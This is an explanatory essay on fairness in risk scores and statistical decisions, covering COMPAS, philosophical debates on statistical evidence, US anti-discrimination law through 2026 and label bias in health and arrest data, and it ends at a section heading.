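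Northpointe answered with the last row of the table, arguing that people with a medium or high score reoffended at nearly the same rate whatever their race, so a judge who relied on the score would not be misled about either group. A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but had unequal error rates at any cutoff between low and high risk. ProPublica replied that the score might serve judges well and still look very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

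The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false positive rate as the share of mistakes among the people a score flags. On that definition, the rate would be 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones, and the disparity that ProPublica reported would vanish. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that reoffenders made up 45.1% of ProPublica's dataset instead of the correct 36.2%. Correcting this changes the figures in the last row of the table but has little effect on the error rates.

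### Why the two standards conflict

Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, the score flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people will reoffend, which statisticians call the base rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
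| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

Group A has more future reoffenders, so the score flags more of its members. The same proportion of flags are mistakes in both groups, but group A has fewer people who will not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. The court could equalise these false positive rates by flagging 280 people in group B who will not reoffend, instead of 120. Then only 39% of the people it flagged in group B would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A.

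Chouldechova's general formula is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have different base rates of reoffending, but the same false negative rate and the same share of flagged people who reoffend, their false positive rates must differ. In Broward County, the difference in base rates would by itself have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9.

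In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups, among reoffenders and also among non-reoffenders, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a model that used only causal features would face the same conflict, as would a judge who estimated risks unaided.

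Some philosophers therefore treat unequal errors as a warning sign and not as unfairness in itself. Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which may indicate how much the designers worried about each kind of error. For every 100 Black reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low, it gave a medium or high score to 151 Black defendants who did not reoffend. For white defendants, the number was 76. But Hellman points out that this ratio also depends on base rates, so a gap could appear even if the designers cared equally about everyone.

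### Taxis, buses and gatecrashers

A defendant might object to a risk score even if its error rates were the same for every group, because it is based on how other people with similar answers behaved. Philosophers debated a closely related objection to trial evidence long before COMPAS existed.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and she cannot see its colour. Red Cab operated six in ten of the taxis in town that night, and Green Cab the rest. Red Cab is probably responsible, and civil courts require only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay. A higher probability doesn't seem to help. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. There is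 a 95% probability that the first man fired it, but convicting him of murder on that basis seems wrong too.

Thomson suspects that people feel these cases lack evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness who thought the taxi looked red would provide such evidence, since the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw. So would the discovery that Red Cab's party for its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl, since the party would explain the accident. Another example would be an apparently drunk driver crashing a red taxi four blocks away soon afterwards, since his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with the accident.

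Thomson argues that without a causal connection, a jury that reaches the right verdict is just lucky. Critics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since people learn what causes what by observing how often things go together. Thomson is willing to grant this. Statistics may determine how confident a jury should be that a witness saw red because the taxi was red, but the jury still needs to be confident about that connection, not just about the proportion of red taxis.

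Her account would allow some of the facts behind a risk score. Unemployment might help explain a later theft, but a ZIP code usually would not. Here she agrees with those who want predictors to use causal features.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a counterfactual test instead. A court's finding is sensitive if the court would probably not have reached it had it been false. Suppose a witness who is right 70% of the time says a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. If the bus had belonged to another company, she would probably have said so. But a court that relied on Blue Bus owning 70% of the local buses would blame Blue Bus whichever company's bus was involved.

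Enoch and colleagues think that courts should value sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems a parent should choose for their children, one that convicts only on evidence of the best philosophical kind or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They adapt their argument about incentives from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. Suppose that 98% of the crowd at a stadium got in without paying, and a court will convict anyone in the crowd on the strength of that figure. John, who is still outside, then has no legal reason to buy a ticket before going in, because the court would convict him whether or not he paid.

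The causal test and the sensitivity test give different results when the evidence concerns a cause of the event. Red Cab's party satisfies Thomson's causal test, but it would have taken place even if a green taxi had hit Mrs Smith, so a finding based on it would not be sensitive. Enoch and colleagues notice a similar problem with motive. A suspect has a motive whether or not he acts on it, yet few people object when a court considers it.

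Risk scores also fail the sensitivity test. A court calculates the score in advance, so it is the same whether the defendant goes on to obey the law or break it. How much this matters for incentives depends on which features the score counts. Counting convictions gives people a reason to avoid a first one, but counting a violent childhood can't influence anyone's behaviour in this way.

### Treating people as individuals

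Put differently, the defendant's complaint is that the score treats him as a member of a group and not as an individual. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, give the example of a college admissions officer who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer answered such complaints by arguing that all judgments about individuals rest on generalisations. A jury that believes an eyewitness is relying on how well people usually see and remember. The value of a reference letter to an employer depends on how often such letters have been right about other people. Equality can even require decision-makers to ignore differences between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that airports search everyone's bags, although some passengers are much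 less likely than others to carry a weapon.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that generalising is not the problem. On his definition, someone treats a person as an individual if they use all the relevant information reasonably available to them, whether or not it is statistical. The admissions officer fails to treat Muhammad as an individual because he had Muhammad's CV and ignored it. This definition would not rule out a risk score. It might support using a longer questionnaire, and even asking about race if that improved the forecast, which most people who make this complaint would not want.

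Eidelson objects that the definition turns a specific wrong into a general duty of "epistemic conscientiousness", or taking care with evidence. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), Eidelson argues that the wrong is failing to respect people as autonomous. On this view, a decision-maker should pay attention to what someone has made of their life and not treat their future choices as settled by the group they belong to. Eidelson later argues that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can require them. For example, if police stop Black teenagers far more often than white ones, two arrests may reveal less about a Black defendant's choices than about a white defendant's.

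This account distinguishes facts that reflect the defendant's own choices, such as a string of burglaries, from facts that do not, such as having a father in prison. A risk score might combine both. Unemployment is harder to classify, because it may result from a decision to quit or from an employer's prejudice. David Wasserman holds a stricter version of the view, in which the mistake is to ignore a person's "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". That version would cast doubt even on the use of criminal records, which few courts would give up.

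Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is quite the right concept. Locking someone up without justification violates their autonomy but need not involve failing to see them as an individual. They think the admissions officer goes wrong by ignoring that Muhammad is an agent with his own beliefs, desires and intentions. The two accounts have similar implications for risk scores, since both object to relying on a defendant's background alone.

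Even when a court is willing to look at the individual, a resident of a poor neighbourhood who is unlikely to reoffend may have trouble showing it, because living there predicts reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this point to Grant, who calls the problem evidentiary unfairness.

### Causes and effects of a crime

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, a companion to *Evidence Without Injustice* by the same three philosophers, begins with a trial for sexual battery. The victim testifies, but there is no physical evidence. Prosecutors want to support the testimony with evidence that the defendant grew up in a violent household and was abused himself, because research shows that people with this background are more likely to commit such crimes.

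A violent childhood is predictive evidence because it may have caused the crime, whereas fingerprints at the scene are diagnostic evidence because they are an effect of it. Most people think fingerprints are better evidence than a violent childhood, but the reverse would be true if causal features were always the fairest basis for a decision.

The paper's explanation is based on the risk of error. If juries rely on childhood violence as evidence, an innocent man who grew up with it is more likely to be wrongly convicted than an innocent man who did not. If poverty and segregation expose more Black children to violence, the risk of wrongful conviction also differs by race. Relying on fingerprints need not have this effect. Suppose that job discrimination makes Black people poorer and that poverty leads some of them to commit burglary. Race then influences who leaves fingerprints at burglaries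 only by influencing who commits the burglaries.

Diagnostic evidence can still be biased. In the paper's hypothetical example, witnesses always tell the truth but will testify only against Black people. Each piece of testimony is reliable, but a guilty white defendant is much more likely than a guilty Black defendant to escape conviction because no one will testify against them.

### Causal equal protection

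Classification parity seems a natural way to check whether innocent people of different races face the same risk. The part of it that concerns false positives is:

P(convicted | Black, innocent) = P(convicted | white, innocent)

The paper argues from three examples that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. The first adapts an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden. Forty people sit in two rooms, and a perfect algorithm calculates each person's true chance of having committed a crime. In one room, ten people have a chance of 0.9 and ten have a chance of 0.1. In the other, ten have a chance of 0.6 and ten have a chance of 0.4. A court convicts anyone whose chance is above 0.5. On average, each room contains ten innocent people, and the court convicts one of them in the first room and four in the second. The false positive rates therefore differ, even though the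 scores are calibrated and the base rates are equal. Yet nobody has a complaint about which room they are in, since moving to the other would not change their verdict.

Critics of Hedden doubt that an example about rooms can settle questions about race, because rooms have no social importance. The second example, adapted from Beigang, therefore uses religion. A court treats youth as evidence of violence. In one county, Christians tend to be younger than Muslims, so innocent Christians are wrongfully convicted more often than innocent Muslims. In another county, both patterns are reversed. Classification parity would imply that the same system is biased against both religions, although religion doesn't affect anyone's age or verdict.

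The third example shows that false positive rates can be equal despite bias. Prosecutors bring both weak and strong cases against Black people but only strong cases against white people, and the jury is prejudiced too. Suppose the jury convicts 20 of 100 innocent white people tried on strong evidence. It convicts 36 of 100 innocent Black people tried on equally strong evidence, and 4 of another 100 tried on weak evidence. The false positive rate is 20% for both races. But an innocent Black defendant facing strong evidence has a 36% risk of conviction, compared with 20% if he had been white, and those facing weak evidence would not have been tried if they had been white.

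The paper's alternative, causal equal protection, replaces observed race and innocence with interventions:

P(convicted | do(Black), do(innocent)) = P(convicted | do(white), do(innocent))

The equation holds if changing a person's race would not change their risk of conviction, assuming they were innocent either way. Fixing innocence removes any influence that race has by affecting who commits crimes. The equation holds for the rooms and the two religions, but fails for the prejudiced jury and for a court that relies on childhood violence resulting partly from racial disadvantage.

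Footprints are a harder case for the principle. Sex influences shoe size, so if the burglar left size 10 prints, an innocent man with size 10 feet is at greater risk than most women. The paper argues that shoe size becomes incriminating only by matching what happened at the scene, so its influence passes through the crime. This is not entirely convincing, because an intervention that makes the man innocent doesn't change his feet, and he still matches the prints.

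Causal equal protection can also require a court to take race into account. Suppose segregation leads more Black people to live near places where crimes occur, so witnesses more often see innocent Black people close to a crime. The paper recommends giving such testimony less weight against Black defendants. Race then affects the verdict in two opposite ways, which should cancel out, much as adding race to the insurer's model corrected for car colour.

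The size of the correction is a problem. Suppose witnesses place 6% of innocent Black suspects near the scene but only 2% of innocent white ones. To equalise the risk to innocent suspects, the court would have to convict on such testimony a third as often when the suspect is Black. If witnesses are equally likely to place guilty suspects of either race near the scene, the court would also convict guilty Black suspects a third as often as guilty white ones where it had no other evidence. The equation covers only the innocent, so it leaves out this drawback.

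COMPAS is a real example of harm from ignoring a protected attribute, in this case sex. Among defendants with high scores in Broward County, ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. The same score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

### From trials to forecasts

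*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* leaves open how far its principle applies outside trials. Forecasts of future crime are an especially difficult case, because a crime that hasn't happened cannot have caused any evidence. The closest substitute is evidence that shares a cause with the predicted crime. For example, an old conviction may result from an addiction that will also lead to new offences. But the conviction is still not an effect of the predicted crime, and a defendant who has since recovered will have the same record as one who has not.

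The equation itself changes when it applies to a forecast. In a trial, the crime comes before the verdict and can influence it through the evidence. A risk score comes before any new offence, so an intervention that prevents the offence has no effect on the score. The condition reduces to:

P(flagged | do(Black)) = P(flagged | do(white))

Race must then have no overall influence on who gets flagged. This is a causal version of demographic parity, a criterion Chouldechova sets aside as difficult to justify in predicting reoffending. It would require Broward County to remove whatever part of the gap between 59% and 35% was due to race, including any part that reflected a real difference in risk. If discrimination had caused more unemployment among Black residents, and unemployment led to crime, a score that met this condition would generally not be calibrated, because Black defendants would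 reoffend more often than white defendants with the same score.

Someone might accept this result for decisions about jail, on the ground that nobody should lose their freedom because of what discrimination has done to their chances. The opposing view is that a conviction condemns a person for something they did, while detention before trial is a precaution. Enoch and colleagues suggest that statistical evidence may not seem suspicious when the aim is to prevent harm or allocate resources. They also note that courts usually consider character evidence when sentencing but not when deciding guilt. The distinction between conviction and precaution is real, but detention before trial still jails people, including some who would not have reoffended.

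The strength of the objection also depends on how a court uses the score. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer drug treatment or job training, a false positive would have meant offering help to someone who didn't need it. Those who needed help but got a low score would have had the complaint, and a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones got low scores.

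## Neutral criteria that track race in United States law

The American constitutional rule on proxies comes from a case about sex discrimination. Massachusetts law placed every veteran who passed a civil service exam above almost everyone who had not served. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, mainly because the military had never drafted women. Helen Feeney had worked for the state for 12 years and took several of the exams to try to get a better job. In 1971 she had the second-highest score for a post with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later she had the third-highest score in another exam and was ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores.

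In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two against Feeney, who had challenged the state's preference for veterans. The majority accepted that the preference had severely limited women's chances and that legislators must have known it would, but held that a neutral law denies equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. The legislature must have chosen or reaffirmed the law at least in part "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its harm to a group. The preference seemed to have begun as help for a small number of ageing Civil War veterans, and the majority found no sign that legislators had kept it to hold women back.

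Justice Stevens noted that the law disadvantaged 1.87 million men as well as 2.95 million women, and he thought that was too many men for a rule meant to favour men. Justice Marshall, dissenting, compared rates instead, noting that 47% of men over 18 were veterans but only 0.8% of women. Although nearly everyone the preference helped was a man, more than half of men got nothing from it. Marshall wanted the state to prove that sex had played no part in its choice, since most states helped veterans in ways that shut out fewer women, such as adding a few points to their exam scores.

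The Court did not require Massachusetts to show that veterans make better dental administrators. The majority acknowledged that the preference did not measure ability and treated it as a legitimate reward for service. A rule that allowed only causal features would have invalidated the preference, but the Court does not read the Constitution to contain such a rule.

### Models without motives

Hellman points out that if a trait counts as a proxy only when someone intends it as one, a learned model will almost never use a proxy, because it has no purposes. But a lender's managers do have purposes, and the *Feeney* test covers decisions to keep a policy as well as to adopt one. Suppose they learn that their model rejects 60% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, and they keep it because it predicts defaults well. They pass the test because they acted in spite of the disparity, but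 they would fail it if they kept the model partly because it rejected Black applicants. One sign of this would be that they would have scrapped an equally accurate model that rejected white applicants at the higher rate, but a plaintiff can rarely prove how managers would have reacted to a model they never had.

Hellman's causal view of discrimination avoids this result. She also leaves open a second way to avoid it, which is to argue that some processes inside a model are enough like acting for a reason. Courts applying *Feeney* have accepted neither argument, so people disadvantaged by a model that nobody meant to be biased usually have to rely on disparate-impact law.

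### Criteria chosen to help

Under *Feeney*, courts may treat a neutral criterion as a proxy only if it has a discriminatory purpose. Hellman notes that the law remains unclear about whether a racial purpose is enough by itself. Colleges have needed an answer since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that they may not favour applicants because of race. The ruling still allows them to consider how race has affected a particular applicant's life.

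Suppose a college favours applicants whose parents did not finish college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. A white applicant from such a family gets the same advantage, but the college chose the criterion because of race.

In a July 2025 memorandum, which Hellman quotes, Attorney General Pam Bondi told institutions that receive federal money that it is illegal to use neutral criteria that function as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Her examples include "lived experience" and recruiting in particular places. Harvard EELP's *DOJ Issued New Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), an entry in a tracker run by the university's environmental law programme, reports that a non-binding list of best practices also discourages using socioeconomic and first-generation status. The entry describes the memorandum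 as reinterpreting the law to forbid many activities that courts had previously allowed.

In 2020 Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for a highly selective public high school and reserved places for the top students at each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%, and a group of parents sued, arguing that the county had intended the drop. A federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because Asian Americans' share of offers still exceeded their share of applicants, which was just under half. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

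In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case from Montgomery County, Maryland. The county uses a lottery to fill places at four selective middle schools. Students qualify for it by test score, and those at affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The parents who sued say the county designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The county calls it "a colorblind lottery". The same appeals court upheld the dismissal of the parents' case because Asian Americans were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants.

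The justices will decide whether parents must show harm by that measure. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 applicants, half of them Asian American, compete for 100 places. Asian Americans won 75 places under an old rule and win 55 under a new one. Their share of places still exceeds their share of applicants, but they have lost 20 places. Comparing their share of places with their share of applicants applies a standard like demographic parity, while comparing results under the two rules estimates what the change of policy caused.

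The parents' lawyers argue that the applicant-pool standard would let a government set a racial target, hit it and escape any inquiry into its motives. Somin (2026), a law professor whose wife helped to represent the Fairfax parents, sides with them in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*. He argues that evidence of an unconstitutional motive should be enough to make the government justify its policy. The other comparison, with results under the old rule, is weak because it treats that rule as the standard of fairness. If the old exam rewarded expensive coaching, a district that replaced it would be taking away an advantage that nobody was entitled to keep.

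The causal comparison is better suited to a case about motive, though, because officials who want fewer students from some group will look at how many places that group would lose under the new rule. Even if they fully succeed, the group may still have a larger share of places than of applicants.

### Does the objection run in both directions?

Hellman and Sonja Starr each argued in 2024 articles that the Constitution permits neutral criteria chosen to increase racial diversity. Brian Fitzpatrick argued in 2007 that Michigan's universities could not use proxies for race after the state's voters banned racial preferences.

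Older voting-rights law supports treating neutral criteria alike whether they are meant to help or harm racial minorities. Oklahoma once excused men from a literacy test if they or their ancestors could vote in 1866, which spared most white voters and almost no Black ones. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1915, although it did not mention race. Oklahoma could not have defended the rule by saying it only wanted to help white people. If the rule was invalid because of its racial purpose, a critic can ask why a preference for first-generation students isn't also invalid when it has a racial purpose.

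A college that chooses a neutral criterion in order to admit more Black students has race in mind, whereas Massachusetts in *Feeney* wanted to help veterans, who were mostly men. This difference makes it harder for the college to argue, as *Feeney* would suggest, that it merely foresees other applicants losing places. Marshall's dissent also weakens that argument. He argued that a legislature that sets out to help one group may also intend to disadvantage another. He was defending women against a preference for veterans, but opponents of race-conscious admissions can now use his reasoning, since a college with a fixed number of places can favour one applicant only by turning another away.

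One explanation for why the law protects race is that race is usually irrelevant to whether someone deserves a job, a loan or a college place. On that view, the direction of the preference doesn't matter, and a college that uses family education as a proxy for race is still selecting on an irrelevant trait. A college that favours first-generation students because their grades understate their ability would do nothing wrong, even if it admitted the same people. Hellman doubts that irrelevance can explain the law. Race often helps to predict outcomes such as repayment, because of the disadvantages that come with it, and the law still forbids using it.

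The other answer is that race deserves protection because governments and employers have used it to keep some groups in an inferior position. On this view, a criterion that helps those groups catch up is very different from one that holds them down. This difference matters for the argument against race-correlated data, which moves from the premise that a correlate's predictive power comes from race or past injustice (premise 3) to the conclusion that relying on it is objectionable (step 4). First-generation status and ZIP codes both correlate with race partly because of past injustice. But a bank that marks down a ZIP code adds to the effects of that injustice, while the college is trying to offset them. Anyone who objects to race-correlated data because of subordination therefore has to consider how the decision-maker uses a feature as well as why it correlates with race.

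The subordination theory is harder to apply to the school cases. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court ruled against San Francisco officials who had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly all other applicants. Someone who thinks race needs protection because of such treatment has reason to worry about a policy designed to reduce the number of Asian American students, and also to care about the long exclusion of Black and Latino children from good schools. Under the theory, both histories matter, but it doesn't include a way to weigh them against each other.

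Hellman's own answer depends on what a criterion expresses. She thinks a preference for first-generation students is much less likely to demean anyone than a preference based on race, so colleges need not treat it like race. She adds that the college's intention has no special importance, which is plausible for first-generation status but less so for a magnet school's cut-off. If leaked emails showed that officials chose the cut-off because they wanted fewer Asian American students, it would soon carry an insulting message. Their intention would then matter even on her account, at least once the public knew of it.

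### Disparate impact at the end of 2026

A plaintiff can bring a disparate impact claim without proving discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress added it to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). Suppose 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass an employer's test. The Black pass rate is 75% of the white pass rate, and federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. If rejected applicants show that the test causes the disparity, the employer must show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicants can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity.

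This standard comes closer than *Feeney* to requiring causal features, because a criterion must bear on the job. But an employer can meet the standard with evidence that test scores correlate with performance, so a feature that merely correlates with performance can pass.

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, on the stated ground that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Agencies have since withdrawn rules under Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money. The Office of the Attorney General had reminded agencies in *Use of the Disparate Impact Standard in Administrative Regulations Under Title VI* (1994) that those rules covered discriminatory effects as well as intentions. The Education Department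 dropped its rule in July 2026, according to ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department also dropped its rule, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Private citizens have been unable to sue under such rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so without the rules, victims of unintentional discrimination have no federal remedy under Title VI.

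Title VII is harder to change, because Congress put disparate impact in the statute. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office accepts disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but only where the disparity strongly suggests intent. It argues that employers who are liable for the disparity alone will make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits, which a colour-blind Constitution forbids. For the phrase "color-blind" it relies on a Supreme Court ruling issued a week earlier in *Allen v. Milligan*, as Reason (2026) notes.

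The worry has some basis in experience. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because it feared a lawsuit over the low number of Black candidates who qualified. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who had done well. According to the Justice Department's summary, the new opinion allows employers to use aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal-background checks if they can show that the practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose.

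Critics answer that the law never made a disparity illegal by itself. NWLC (2026), a women's rights organisation, stresses that employers are liable only for practices that business needs do not justify. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute, and that disparate impact remains enforceable under federal and state law. They too want to "smoke out" hidden intent, but they also want to remove unintended barriers that cannot be justified.

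The two sides disagree partly about how hard it is for an employer to justify a test. If a proper study of a test costs more than the test is worth, an employer may well find it cheaper to balance its workforce by race, as the Justice Department fears. But an employer has little reason to look for an equally good test that excludes fewer people if any useful test is acceptable.

The opinion has changed enforcement more than it has changed the law. It does not bind courts, as Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains, and workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under Title VII. But Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how employers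 are struggling to decide whether to keep checking their screening tools for disparities, which they might otherwise discover only when a rejected applicant sues.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got an offer. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says employers, not its software, decide whom to hire.

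In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed. She reasoned that employers may have handed part of their hiring to Workday, which would make the company their agent. But she dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Because the *Feeney* approach requires intent, applicants rejected by software may have to rely on disparate-impact claims.

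Mobley may also be able to avoid the dispute over proxies. Title VII lets plaintiffs challenge a decision process as a whole if they can show that its parts cannot be separated, which is often true of a learned model. He would then have to prove only that the screening causes a disparity, not that any one feature stands in for race. A less harmful alternative may also be easier to find than it was with paper tests, because engineers can train many versions of a model and compare their accuracy and their effects on each group.

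In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's right to sue. The agency probably would not take his side on race today. However, in May 2025 the judge allowed his age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action. A separate statute covers age, and the Constitution restricts classifications by age far less than those by race, so the argument from a colour-blind Constitution does not apply to that claim. If courts accepted the argument, older applicants could still sue over unintended effects of screening software, but Black applicants rejected by the same software could not.

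## Health-need scores and kidney-function equations

Organisations that worry about discrimination usually start by removing race from their models. Two formulas from American medicine offer a test of that step. A widely used score of patients' health needs did not include race but still favoured white patients. The standard equations for kidney function included race for more than 20 years, until critics persuaded the profession to drop it.

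The health-need score is used to select patients for programmes that give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments. These programmes cost too much to offer to everyone. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one commercial algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

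Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure and diabetes were also worse at every level of the score.

To simulate a list without this gap, the researchers replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races near the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could select patients this way, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict.

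### Cost as a label for need

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs, to predict what each patient would cost the following year. It did this about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients who were equally ill, as measured by their number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients.

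race → access to care → cost ← health need

Everyone in the study had insurance, but a poor patient may still struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

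Suppose that treatment costs $2,000 per condition, and white patients are treated for all their conditions but Black patients are treated for only four in five. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score.

A rule requiring causal features would not solve this problem. Living near a specialist and having paid sick leave both lead people to use more care, so both raise costs. A model limited to causes of its label could keep these features, and would then give higher scores to people who already find it easy to see a doctor. Adding race would make matters worse, because the model would learn to predict lower costs for Black patients with the same illnesses.

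Changing the label helped much more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Model trained to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
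| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers to train the model on a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with equal scores fell by 84%.

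Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that estimates the risk of diabetes but was trained on doctors' diagnoses. Its scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to get a diagnosis when they have the disease. This happened even though the model used race as an input.

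*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide to such problems by Obermeyer and colleagues. They warn that an algorithm that predicts a biased label will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include". But if the label is right, they say, developers may want to include race and ZIP code, which can make the predictions more accurate.

### Arrests as a label for crime

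Courts have the same difficulty with arrests. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol:

offending → arrest ← policing of the neighbourhood

The defence that COMPAS was calibrated by race relied on data about new arrests. A score can be calibrated for arrests but not for crime, just as the hospital's score was calibrated for cost but not for illness. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite research from Seattle showing that police arrested Black people who delivered illegal drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same, because the police concentrated on certain areas.

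Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a court's model each defendant's neighbourhood, to correct for differences in policing, can backfire. Suppose two men each have two past arrests. The first lives in a heavily policed district, where one offence in four leads to an arrest, and the second in a district where one in ten does. Their records suggest about eight past offences for the first man and 20 for the second. If each man's offending then moves halfway towards an average of four, the first will commit six further offences and the second 12. The first man can therefore expect more new arrests, 1.5 against 1.2, despite committing half as many offences.

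A model trained on arrests and given the district will therefore rate the first man as the greater risk, although he will probably commit half as many crimes. A model given only their records will rate them equally, which is still wrong but closer to the truth. The past arrest is a collider because offending and policing both influence it, so among people with the same record, those who were policed more heavily tend to have committed fewer crimes.

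The paper proves a more general result for models that are linear in the feature. If, among people who are alike in their other features, a feature correlates with the label in one direction and with the target in the other, then leaving it out makes predictions of the target at least as accurate. Policing influences arrests, so a rule that only required features to be causes of the label would keep policing as a feature.

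The condition is harder to check for crime than for health, because hospitals can measure some aspects of health directly, such as blood pressure, while nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had arrest data from 25,918 felony cases in one American county but had to simulate the offences. Whether the model should include location depended on what they assumed about neighbourhoods and crime.

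### A multiplier for Black patients

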